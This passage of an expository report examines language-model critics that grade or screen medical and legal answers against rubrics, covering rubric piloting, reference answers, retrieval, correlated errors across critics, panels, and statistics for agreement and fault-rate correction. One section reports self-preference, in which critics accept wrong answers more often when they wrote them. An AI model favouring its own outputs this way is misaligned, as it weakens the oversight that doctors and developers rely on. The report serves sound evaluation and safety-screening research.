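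A doctor has to write a rubric only once per question, however many answers the critic then scores, so this is practical for a test set or a fixed set of training questions. It is much harder when patients are asking new questions all day, because no doctor can write a rubric before each reply. A system that screens live answers needs general criteria, rubrics for common types of question, or a model that drafts rubrics on the spot.

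Model-written rubrics have a mixed record. Nagl reports that they fell short of expert rubrics in comparisons so far, and that agreement with people dropped when models elaborated on human-written criteria. But in essay scoring, rubrics that a model refined against human-scored essays matched detailed rubrics written by people.

The source material may explain some of the difference. In the unfavourable comparisons that Nagl examines most closely, the models had no reference answer to work from. In Lee, On and colleagues' study, a model extracted the issues from court judgments, so judges had already supplied the legal substance. The researchers corrected the 300 test cases by hand, and two groups of lawyers then applied the rubrics to answers to 44 of them. Their agreement was 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lawyers could evidently apply these rubrics consistently,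 but the rubrics may still have omitted things a good lawyer would look for. Models may draft decent rubrics from an expert document that contains the answer but poor ones when they have to supply the expertise themselves, though no experiment described here tests this directly.

Nagl wants an examiner to approve the rubric, whoever drafts it. A reference answer doesn't settle how many points a step is worth or which alternatives are equally good, so a model that drafts a rubric from it has to guess. Nagl suggests labeling each criterion in the draft by its origin, so the examiner knows which ones to check most carefully. The labels would show whether a criterion restates the task or the reference answer, adds an alternative, proposes a weight, or rests on an assumption. Nagl would finalize the rubric before grading starts. If someone found a defect later, the examiner would issue a new version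 and regrade every affected answer, since otherwise two equally good answers could get different scores.

Chen and colleagues also used models to find weak rubrics. They scored answers from a small, a medium and a large model of the same family, and flagged questions on which the larger models did not score clearly higher. A model-assisted process proposed repairs, which experts had to confirm, and the researchers dropped questions that still failed to separate the models. This method takes little effort to catch vague criteria, but it relies on the larger model giving the better answer. It could also remove questions on which all three models make the same mistake, which are among the most useful for testing a critic.

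### Defensible alternatives and missing steps

A rubric describes the answer its writer had in mind. If several drugs suit a patient with high blood pressure equally well, a criterion that names one of them fails an answer that recommends another. German examination law forbids examiners from marking a defensible solution as wrong if the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons, though a weak argument may still earn fewer points. Nagl concludes that criteria should reward the argument rather than the result alone.

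This is harder when an alternative answer changes which steps come next. In an example from Nagl's survey, step A is worth 4 points and step B is worth 6, and B matters only if the answer to A is yes. Step A might be whether two parties formed a contract, and step B whether one of them broke it. The examiner expects students to find a contract, but one student argues, defensibly and well, that there was none. She earns all 4 points for A and stops there, because on her answer there is no contract to break.

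With a denominator of ten, she scores 40 percent, the highest score possible on her path, because she loses 6 points for omitting a discussion that her own sound reasoning made unnecessary. With a denominator of four, she scores 100 percent, while a classmate who finds a contract and earns 4 points for A and 5 for B gets only 90 percent, although he has done more of the work that the exam was testing. The smaller denominator can also hurt her, because losing one point on A would lower her score by 25 percentage points and his by 10.

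Someone has to decide how much good work on the short path is worth, so no formula can settle this. Nagl would give that path its own criteria, weighted for equal performance instead of equal length, and have the examiner set a rule for the total. The examiner could, for instance, award further points for answering the best arguments that a contract did exist. An exam can also tell students to discuss B in any case, as a fallback, which makes all ten points available to everyone. In every version, the critic has to record why B is missing, since "not met" would treat the student as if she had forgotten it. If an answer takes a path nobody foresaw, Nagl would send it to the examiner.

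### Errors that follow from earlier errors

If the student wrongly concludes that there is no contract, she loses points on A. German examination law forbids the examiner to penalize the same mistake again in steps that depend on it, though the examiner decides how heavily to penalize the original mistake. The critic therefore has to judge those later steps as if the student's conclusion were correct, while still counting any new mistakes.

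Few rubrics state that sound work after an early error should still earn credit, and a strict rubric can prevent it. PLawBench grants credit for reasoning only if an answer follows the correct logical sequence. This stops a lucky conclusion from earning marks, but an answer with an early error may also lose credit for sound work later on. As of October 2026, Nagl had found no study that tested an automatic grader of legal answers on either follow-on errors or alternative solutions.

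The rule needs adjusting for advice to patients. Suppose a child weighs 44 pounds, or about 20 kilograms, but an answer mistakenly uses 44 kilograms. At 10 milligrams per kilogram, it recommends 440 milligrams of a drug instead of 200. The multiplication is right, and an exam candidate should lose marks only for misreading the weight. But the child would still get more than twice the intended dose. Separate criteria for reading the weight and for the multiplication would show a developer what went wrong. A critic that screens answers for patients also needs a criterion for the final dose, and an answer that fails it should be withheld even if it meets every other criterion.

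### Single errors that should fail an answer

Adding up points handles such errors badly, because good work elsewhere can outweigh them. In a Polish study, a critic that had the official criteria gave high marks to three written judgments that the examiners had failed for fundamental errors. A penalty helps, but its effect shrinks as the rubric grows. Suppose the chest-pain rubric had 40 positive points. An answer that recommended an antacid first could miss the 10 points for emergency care, lose another 10 as a penalty, and still score 20 out of 40 by doing everything else well.

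The alternative is a rule that certain errors fail an answer whatever its total score. Nagl recommends defining these errors in advance, because examiners disagree about which ones should fail an answer. No one has tested whether such a rule would have caught the failures in the Polish study. The rule also makes the critic's own mistakes more serious, because a critic that misreads "do not try an antacid first" as a recommendation will fail a sound answer outright. Doctors should probably keep the list of these errors short and review the verdicts based on it.

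### Piloting a rubric

Experts can write a detailed rubric that other experts struggle to use. Nagl describes *JudgmentBench*, a 2026 experiment in which practising attorneys judged answers written at three levels of quality. When the attorneys compared answers in pairs, their choices closely matched the intended order (correlation 0.91). Their rubric scores barely matched it (0.15), and they agreed only moderately when using the rubrics. The researchers had created the quality levels by prompting a model, which may have made the overall differences unusually easy to see. But nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers before the attorneys used them.

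Before a critic uses the chest-pain rubric, two doctors could run a quick pilot by independently applying it to the same twenty answers. They should compare verdicts criterion by criterion, because disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. Suppose the criterion still reads "tells the patient to seek emergency care", and one answer says to go to hospital if the pain lasts another hour. One doctor marks the criterion as met and the other does not, because they have read "seek" differently. Adding "now, without waiting to see whether the pain passes" to the criterion removes the ambiguity.

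Sometimes the doctors interpret a criterion the same way but disagree about the medicine. Better wording can't resolve that, so whoever approves the rubric has to choose a standard or accept both positions as defensible. After rewriting a criterion, the doctors should test it on new answers, since they fitted the wording to the old ones.

The two doctors may also agree perfectly on a rubric that lacks an important criterion because both overlooked it. To check for this, they can say, before scoring each answer, whether they would send it to the patient. If both would refuse to send an answer that then scores well, they should write down their reason and turn it into a new criterion.

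## Choosing the critic and giving it the facts it needs

A rubric usually gives a critic only some of an expert's knowledge. For example, one criterion might be "states the correct deadline for suing the hospital". The critic can apply it only if it has learned the deadline in that jurisdiction or been given it. If the deadline is two years but the critic uses three, it will pass an answer that gives three years, and a patient who relies on that answer could lose her claim.

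### What a critic can judge unaided

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how far critics depend on their own knowledge. It used 160 business and finance questions, written with reference answers by financial professionals, and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test. Six models answered all 200 questions. Each of the 1,200 answers received three human grades, and a single mistake made the whole answer incorrect. The financial professionals graded the finance answers. The researchers excluded the 14 percent of cases without a clear verdict.

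Five of the six models then acted as critics. Because people had already marked these models' own answers, the researchers could separate the questions a critic had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. For GPT-4o, Cohen's kappa with the human markers was as follows:

| Task | GPT-4o's own answer | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
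| Choose the correct answer of two | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Choose the correct answer of two | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Pass or fail one answer | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Pass or fail one answer | Incorrect | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

The pairwise rows give the fairest comparison because every pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer. The share of correct answers can differ between the two pass-or-fail rows, and this also affects kappa. Without a reference, GPT-4o's pairwise kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on those it could not. The other four critics also scored lower on questions they could not answer, with Phi 4 falling from 0.67 to slightly below chance.

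Missing knowledge probably explains most of the drop in kappa on questions that a model gets wrong, because a human-written reference raised GPT-4o's kappa on these questions from 0.30 to 0.83. These questions may also be harder to grade.

Newer critics can answer more questions, but they still struggle where they lack the answer. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open models on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. They computed the correct answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Six systems, five of which looked up material before answering, produced 4,530 answers, and about a fifth were correct. The critics' kappas with the computed verdicts depended heavily on what they received:

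| Critic | Computed answer | Retrieved material | Question and answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Given only the question and answer, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 31 percent of the correct answers and accepted 11 percent of the wrong ones. The answer to many of the questions is a median or a count across a large set of papers, which a model is unlikely to have memorised. Answers to medical questions are more often in a textbook, so a strong critic should do better on them unaided.

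*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) adds weaker support. Critics picked out correct answers less reliably on questions that the answering model rarely got right. But the answering model's success rate measures how hard a question was for that model, and the critic may still have known the answer.

To apply these findings when choosing a critic, a developer can have each candidate answer a sample of the questions and ask an expert to mark the answers. If a candidate doesn't mention bleeding when asked about taking warfarin with ibuprofen, it should not judge answers to such questions without help.

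### Reference answers

An expert's reference answer helps a critic most directly, but it takes a lot of expert time. Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions took about an hour each to write, clean and verify, including the reference. An expert can save time by checking a model's answer instead of writing one. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five critics had an overall kappa of 0.61 with its verified answers as references, compared with 0.69 with human-written references and 0.46 with no reference.

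An expert still has to check reference answers that a model writes. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. When they gave critics references with deliberate errors, the overall kappa fell to 0.21, considerably lower than with no reference.

Even with a correct reference, a critic may rely on what it learned in training instead. For example, if a hospital changes the recommended dose of a drug after the critic was trained, the critic may mark an answer with the new dose wrong even though it matches the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) simulated such conflicts in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with other answers and telling thirteen critics to judge only by the reference. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to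 49.8 percent when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, and from 99.1 to 77.1 percent when it was a plausible one. The critics mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the new reference.

GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points in these tests. Among the open models, Qwen-3-30B lost up to 49.3 points, while a version that reasons at length before answering lost at most 13.8. More detailed instructions and worked examples didn't solve the problem, so the choice of critic seems to matter more than the prompt. Newer critics' tendency to follow the reference is also a drawback when the reference is wrong. Krumdick and colleagues saw some critics correctly override a faulty reference. A critic that always follows the reference would apply the error to every answer it grades.

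Reference answers cause a different problem when several answers are acceptable. Two good summaries of one news article, for example, can select different facts. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that giving a critic the article made its complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82 percent of that gain. The critic presumably treated harmless differences from the reference as faults. A reference helped on questions with a single answer.

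Medical and legal answers fall between these extremes. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a critic with reference answers reached a kappa of 0.65 with medical experts. It relied on surface overlap with the reference more than the experts did, and often missed errors of context. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a critic agreed with two of the paper's authors in 88 percent of cases when judging answers to Korean statute questions, for which an agency had published official answers. The critic rejected about 15 percent of the answers the human raters accepted, but accepted only about 3 percent of those they rejected. It was sometimes too strict with answers that were consistent with the facts but less specific.

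That strictness is tolerable if a lawyer reviews every rejected answer, but in training it could teach a policy model to imitate the official wording. Nagl rates critics that rely on a reference answer as failing the requirement to credit defensible alternatives.

Adding more references raised accuracy only slightly in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), where eleven critics averaged 81.4 percent with one reference and 82.3 percent with five. The study used general writing and instruction tasks, where five good answers may not differ much in substance. In law, a second reference that argues for the opposite conclusion could help more, but a lawyer still has to anticipate that conclusion and write or approve the answer.

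### Retrieved sources and tools

In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the critic's prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists clinical guidelines, drug references and patient records among the possible material. Statutes and judgments could serve the same purpose in law. An expert doesn't have to answer each question in advance, but someone has to keep the collection current.

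A critic may need the source text to catch an error, as an example from Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak shows. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that its retrieved passages did not give enough information, though one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A critic given only the reply found no fault in three attempts, but it identified the error when it was also given the passages.

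They also tested three critics whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty items a critic flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The critics' balanced accuracy was 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it, so the worst critic with the source easily beat the best one without it.

A critic without the relevant material can also make the work worse. In another experiment, a model revised its work on the advice of a critic that had not seen the instructions, and the share of requirements it met fell from 84 to 70 percent. When the researchers told the model to revise but gave it no critique, the share rose to 87 percent.

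The critic needs the right source. A plausible but wrong document raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. In law, such a document might be a repealed version of a statute or the equivalent statute from another state. The critic needs little text if the search works well. With only the most relevant 11 percent of the source, it still found 98 percent of the errors it found with all of it. These figures need replication. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, who work at the company Hosho, set numerical targets before running their tests, and only 32 of their 81 tested predictions met them.

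Retrieval barely helped Claude Opus 5.5 on the solar-cell questions, because eight passages can't establish a median across hundreds of papers. It should work much better when one passage states the fact, such as a drug's maximum daily dose. But a search based only on the answer can miss what the answer omits. If an answer about back pain never mentions warfarin, for example, the search may not find the page on interactions. The search should therefore also use the patient's question and medical record.

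Tools help with facts that nobody has written down, such as the result of a calculation. A critic with a calculator can check a child's dose, and one with access to a legal database can confirm that a cited case exists. Engineers have to build and maintain the critic's connections to these tools, and a tool can only answer the query the critic sends.

Han and colleagues tested a more limited version of this, in which the critic inspected another system's database queries. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6 percent of that system's wrong answers without the queries, and 26.0 percent with the queries and their results. It detected, for instance, that a query had computed a mean instead of a median. When given the computed answer, it accepted only 0.8 percent. A critic that runs its own queries might do better, unless it makes the same mistake as the policy model and treats the matching result as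 confirmation.

Some checks do not need a language model. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak tested a small entailment model, which only judges whether one statement follows from another text. When given the source, it found 93 percent of the errors, while a language-model critic found 92 percent, and it raised a quarter fewer false complaints. However, it scored barely above chance on summaries that paraphrased their source. It may therefore suit checking that a discharge letter repeats the prescribed dose, but not judging a loosely worded explanation to a patient.

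### Larger models and medical models

A small critic with the right facts can outperform a large one without them. In Krumdick and colleagues' pass-or-fail test, Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written references reached kappas of 0.54 on questions it could answer and 0.56 on those it could not. GPT-4o without references reached 0.46 and 0.16. But size matters even when every critic has the reference. Given the computed answers to the solar-cell questions, the small models reached at most 0.67, while Claude Opus 5.5 was nearly perfect. Developers should supply the facts first, then test whether a cheaper critic uses them accurately enough.

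A critic tuned on medical text might need less outside help, but *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of 49 healthcare studies used a critic adapted to medicine. Those 6 include studies whose critics were only told to act as experts.

Telling a model to act as an expert gives it no new facts, and the effects are erratic. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, it raised GPT-4's agreement with dietitians on accuracy from 56 to 67 percent, but lowered its agreement with psychologists on clarity from 70 to 40 percent. Tuning a model on medical text can add facts. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites the study by Diekmann and colleagues, in which OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, had 89 percent raw agreement with human labels on missing content. That figure alone does not show whether the medical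 tuning helped. Tuning also cannot add guidance published after it was done, so a tuned model still needs the current guideline.

### Self-preference and shared errors

Many developers use the same model, or two closely related ones, as critic and policy model. This can lead to self-preference, a model's tendency to overrate its own answers (Panickssery et al., 2024, cited in Krumdick et al.). In Krumdick and colleagues' data, critics on average accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers. The gap was especially large when the critic had no reference answer or used its own answer as the reference. Human-written references reduced the gap.

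This pattern could arise because a critic favours its own style, or because it has learned something false and repeats it. A critic from another company may have a different style, but it can easily have learned the same falsehood.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues warn that agreement between such models may reflect shared ignorance. They did not measure this, but current practice gives reason for concern. Of the 49 studies they reviewed, 36 used a critic from the GPT family, including 27 that used no other family, and only two tested for self-preference.

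The evidence that errors are shared across companies is stronger. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites two earlier studies. Kim and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that larger, more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Choosing the strongest critic therefore reduces the number of errors but may increase the share that a strong policy model also makes.

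Rao and Callison-Burch then tested whether a different kind of critic makes different errors. A decision model returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and writes no explanation. They compared two such models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All of them judged 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion from seven human-labelled datasets, which covered essays, chat replies, chemistry answers and health conversations.

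The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models, which cost 16 to 357 times as much. But the two kinds of model made many of the same errors. The researchers took the 84 verdicts on which Jev was wrong and most confident, and compared them with three language models' verdicts on the same cases. The language model gave the same wrong verdict in 96 percent of these comparisons, when independent errors would have produced about 50 percent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 48 percent. More expensive language models gave the same wrong verdict as Jev in 95 percent of comparisons.

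Some of these may not be real errors. Several people had rated 72 of Jev's confident errors, and they disagreed with one another on 62 of them, so the critics may have given a defensible minority verdict. The 84 cases also come from ratings of essays, general answers and dialogue, not from medicine. On the health conversations, the overlap was weaker, but the errors were still far from independent. Language models repeated 44 percent of the Decider's confident errors, compared with 25 percent expected by chance.

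### Why a panel helps less than its size suggests

Developers often use several critics, hoping one will catch what another misses. For example, a system might use three critics that each miss 10 percent of 1,000 unsafe answers, and withhold an answer if any critic objects.

If three critics each miss 10 percent of 1,000 unsafe answers and their errors are independent, then on average the first misses 100, the second catches 90 of those, and the third catches 9 of the remaining 10. One unsafe answer gets through, or 0.1 percent. If all three miss the same 100 answers, the panel still misses 10 percent.

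Real panels probably fall somewhere in between. For example, 50 of the answers might involve a drug interaction that none of the critics knows, while each critic independently misses 50 of the other 950. Each critic's miss rate is still 10 percent. The panel catches nearly all of the 950 but misses the other 50, so its miss rate is about 5 percent. Adding more critics with the same gap in their knowledge would not bring it below 5 percent.

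Adding critics can increase false alarms even when it doesn't reduce misses. If each of three critics wrongly flags 10 percent of sound answers and these mistakes are independent, a panel that flags an answer whenever any critic does will wrongly flag 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, of sound answers. If each critic also misses 10 percent of flawed answers, again independently, a majority vote would reduce both misses and false alarms to 2.8 percent. But it can't correct an error that most of the critics share.

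Rao and Callison-Burch found that panels that took the median verdict were never reliably more accurate than their best single critic. But a developer may not know in advance which critic is best, and a panel offers some protection against choosing a poor one. The researchers also simulated cascades, in which a decision model handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. Even with the confidence cutoff chosen in hindsight, cascades that used the cheaper language models beat the best single critic by at most 2.7 percentage points. On most of the datasets, though, a cascade could match the best language model at less than half the cost.

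A panel can still perform well against experts. *LEXam* (2025) had a panel of critics grade 50 answers to law exam questions, then compared the panel with each of three legal experts in turn, measuring which came closer to the average grade of the other two experts. The panel came closer every time. But this test did not compare the panel with a single critic, so one good model might have done as well.

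Giving critics different evidence may help more than using models from different companies. For the patient on warfarin, one critic could work from a drug reference and another from the patient's record, while ordinary code checks the dose. Even if every model has wrongly learned that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the drug reference can still contain the warning.

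## Testing the critic against experts

A critic may miss the warning about warfarin and ibuprofen even when it has the drug reference. To find out how often this happens, a developer has to compare the critic's verdicts with those of experts who judged the same answers.

### Collecting the expert labels

The critic should be tested on answers from its intended use. If it will screen replies to patients, the test should use real patients' messages, with their gaps and misspellings, and replies from the policy model that will be deployed. Several doctors then label each reply separately, using the same rubric and source material as the critic. They must not see the critic's verdict or one another's because, as Nagl notes, graders tend to move their grades towards one they have already seen.

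Dangerous replies are usually rare, so a small random sample contains too few to measure what a critic misses. If 2 percent of replies are dangerous, 100 random replies contain about two of them, and finding 50 takes about 2,500. Even 50 give only a rough estimate of the critic's recall, the share of dangerous replies it flags. If it catches 45 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 79 to 96 percent. A developer can add dangerous replies from past incidents or ask doctors to write some, though planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. If the developer collects dangerous replies only from those the critic has flagged, the test will contain none of the critic's misses.

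The next step is to measure how often the doctors agree with one another. If they rarely agree, a critic that disagrees with them may not be wrong. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) did this at a German university hospital. It compared each critic's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with one another on the same items, because some criteria are harder to agree on than others.

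### Measures of agreement and error

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Share of answers on which critic and expert give the same verdict |
| Cohen's kappa | (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) |
| Intraclass correlation | Variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between graders of the same answer) |
| Recall | Dangerous answers flagged / all dangerous answers |
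| False alarm rate | Sound answers flagged / all sound answers |
| Area under the ROC curve | Probability that a random dangerous answer gets a higher danger score than a random sound one |

The intraclass correlation, in its simplest form, measures how closely graders agree on numerical scores such as exam grades. It is close to 1 when scores vary mainly because the answers differ, and close to 0 when they vary mainly because the graders differ. According to Nagl, it was 0.63 for three blind reviewers of German case solutions.

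The choice of measure can decide which critic looks better. Suppose two critics screen the same 10,000 answers, of which 200 are dangerous.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Dangerous answers flagged | 180 | 124 |
| Dangerous answers missed | 20 | 76 |
| Sound answers flagged | 490 | 98 |
| Total flags | 670 | 222 |
| Raw agreement with experts | 94.9% | 98.3% |
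| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Critic B scores higher than Critic A on both agreement measures but misses nearly four times as many dangerous answers. Raw agreement is especially misleading here because a critic that never flagged anything would score 98 percent, higher than A.

Kappa does expose the critic that never flags, because that critic scores 0. Kappa adjusts for how often A and the experts would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. The experts call 98 percent of the answers sound and A passes 93.3 percent, so by chance both would approve 0.98 × 0.933, or 91.43 percent, and both would object to 0.02 × 0.067, or 0.13 percent. That makes chance agreement about 91.57 percent. A's actual agreement is 94.90 percent, so its kappa is (94.90 − 91.57) / (100 − 91.57), or about 0.40. But kappa gives a missed danger and a false alarm the same weight, and A has 392 more false alarms than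 B.

Kappa also depends on how common dangerous answers are. If half of the answers in the test were dangerous, and each critic kept its recall and false alarm rate, A would score 0.85 and B 0.61. A developer using kappa would therefore choose A after adding dangerous answers to the test set, but B after sampling at random. Recall and false alarm rate do not change with the share of dangerous answers, as long as the added answers are about as hard to judge as natural ones.

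Pakull and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they tested critics that checked sections of patient letters for clinical errors. The critic with the highest recall, 0.90, had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the experts. It scored 0.52 on Gwet's coefficient, an alternative to kappa, while the median was about 0.84. A hospital that chose its critic by agreement would have rejected the one that caught the most errors.

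Whether A is worth its false alarms depends on how long a review takes. A raises 448 more flags than B and catches 56 more dangerous answers. If a doctor needs five minutes per flag, she spends 40 minutes for each additional dangerous answer caught. Many hospitals would probably spend that time to catch a potentially fatal drug interaction, but perhaps not to catch a clumsy sentence.

A and B could even be the same critic with two different cutoffs. Many critics can give each answer a danger score, and a developer chooses the score at which the system flags an answer. Lowering this cutoff raises both recall and the false alarm rate. The ROC curve plots one against the other for every possible cutoff, and the area under it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. This area is useful for comparing critics before anyone has chosen a cutoff, but it also includes performance at false alarm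 rates that no clinic would tolerate. Before deploying a critic, a developer should compare the candidates' recall at a false alarm rate the doctors can handle.

### Comparing the critic and the experts on the same footing

Studies often compare the critic with the majority verdict of a panel but compare experts only with one another, which favors the critic. Suppose three doctors and a critic each judge 90 percent of answers correctly, with independent mistakes. Any two doctors agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent, of the answers. The majority of the three is right on 97 percent, and the critic agrees with that majority on 88 percent. The critic therefore appears to outperform the doctors, 88 percent to 82 percent, although it is exactly as good as each of them. Comparing a doctor with a majority that includes her own vote favors the doctor instead, because she would match that majority 91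 percent of the time.

The difference can be large. In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 American law professors graded the same essays. The reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's grade and 0.96 for the average of all 17. Under the standard formula for the reliability of an average, k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where r is the reliability of one grader and k is the number of graders, averaging the grades of just three such professors would give a reliability of 0.81.

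The alternative annotator test removes this distortion by leaving one expert out at a time. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed it for at least three experts and 50 to 100 items. For each answer, the test compares how well the critic and the excluded expert match the remaining experts. Suppose three doctors label 100 answers and the test leaves out the first. The critic matches the other two better than the first doctor does on 8 answers, worse on 12, and equally well on 80. A tie counts for both, so the critic does at least as well as the first doctor on 88 percent of the answers, and the doctor does at least as well as the critic on 92 percent.

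The critic can score somewhat lower than a doctor and still win the comparison, because human labels cost more. The test subtracts a margin from the doctor's figure, and Calderon and colleagues set this margin at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers. In the example, the critic wins because its 0.88 is significantly higher than 0.92 − 0.2, or 0.72. The test is repeated for the other two doctors, with a correction for running several tests. The critic passes if it wins at least half of these comparisons, though a developer can require more when the stakes are high.

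The test has a serious weakness when faults are rare. If two of the 100 answers are dangerous and all three doctors recognise both, a critic that never flags anything ties with each doctor on 98 answers and loses on two, so it passes easily. In such cases, developers should use the variant that Calderon and colleagues offer for unevenly distributed labels. They should also test each criterion separately, since a good overall result can hide a weak result on one criterion. When models rated photographs of skin lesions, for example, they passed the test for colour features but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

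*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for cases where different experts label different answers. The test repeatedly resamples the answers, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one with the critic's. It then uses Krippendorff's alpha to compare agreement in the all-human and mixed panels. By default, the critic passes if, allowing for sampling error, it increases disagreement by no more than 10 percent. This test is much harder on a critic that never flags, whose labels would reduce the panel's alpha from 1 to about 0.5 in the example with two dangerous answers.

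With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35 percent. The figure was 47 percent when each model used whichever prompt worked best, but picking the prompt after seeing the results favors the models. The datasets covered text, images, audio and video, and the outcome depended mostly on the task. About 100 items were often enough.

Omar and colleagues could check the test on one image dataset because it came with correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average human labeller passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but labels for objects in small pictures are much easier to verify than judgements of medical advice. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because a critic that answers at random can pass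 when people hardly agree. A test against human labels also cannot reveal an error that the experts share with the critic.

### Correcting a measured fault rate

Developers often want to know what share of a policy model's answers is dangerous, but the share that a critic flags is a poor estimate. Critic A flags 6.7 percent of the answers, when the true share is 2 percent. If a developer tested an old policy model with A and a new one with B, the apparent fault rate could fall from 6.7 to 2.2 percent even if the new model were no better. Yet most evaluations either treat critics' verdicts as the truth or apply only rough fixes, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

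Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their solution, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, uses the test's recall and its specificity, which is 1 minus the false alarm rate. Flags come partly from dangerous answers and partly from sound ones:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

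true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For critic A, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.017 / 0.85, which is 2 percent. For critic B, it is 0.0122 / 0.61, also 2 percent.

The result is exact only because the example assumes that the developer knows both error rates. In practice, the developer estimates them from expert labels, and when faults are rare, small mistakes in these estimates greatly change the corrected rate. If the developer uses the doctors' labels to estimate A's specificity and gets 0.96 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate rises to 3.1 percent, while an estimate of 0.94 lowers it to 0.8 percent.

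*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. It also gives the ratio of sound to dangerous answers that experts should label, which comes to about ten to one for critic A. If doctors labelled 2,000 sound and 200 dangerous answers and found the error rates assumed above, the interval for the true rate would run from about 0.7 to 3.3 percent. If they instead ignored the critic and labelled 2,200 randomly chosen answers, the interval would be narrower, from about 1.4 to 2.6 percent.

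A critic helps most when about half of the answers are faulty, and even then it has to be accurate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven critics on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. With the correction, none of the critics gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, which the researchers consider easier, GPT-4.1-mini gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone.

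The correction can still save work because a developer can reuse the error rates. If the share of dangerous answers rises, the formula remains valid, provided the critic's recall and specificity stay the same. They may change with a new policy model, whose mistakes can be harder to notice. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined the formula's denominator, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one critic's J was 0.38 for answers from the model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Applying one set of error rates to both models there produced a confident estimate in favour of the weaker one. A developer who compares two policy models should therefore have experts label some answers from each.

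### How many expert labels a critic can save

Prediction-powered inference, a second method of correction, does not estimate recall and specificity. A developer runs the critic on a large number of answers and has experts label a small random sample of them. The difference between the experts and the critic on this sample then corrects the critic's rate on the rest:

estimated rate = critic's rate on the unlabelled answers + (experts' rate − critic's rate) on the labelled answers

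For example, if the doctors find 20 dangerous answers among 1,000 and critic A flags 67 of the same 1,000, the correction is −4.7 percentage points. If A also flags 6.7 percent of the remaining answers, the estimated share of dangerous answers is 6.7 − 4.7 = 2 percent. The labelled sample has to come from the same mix of answers as the rest. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, this method goes wrong if faults have become more common or rarer since the experts labelled their sample.

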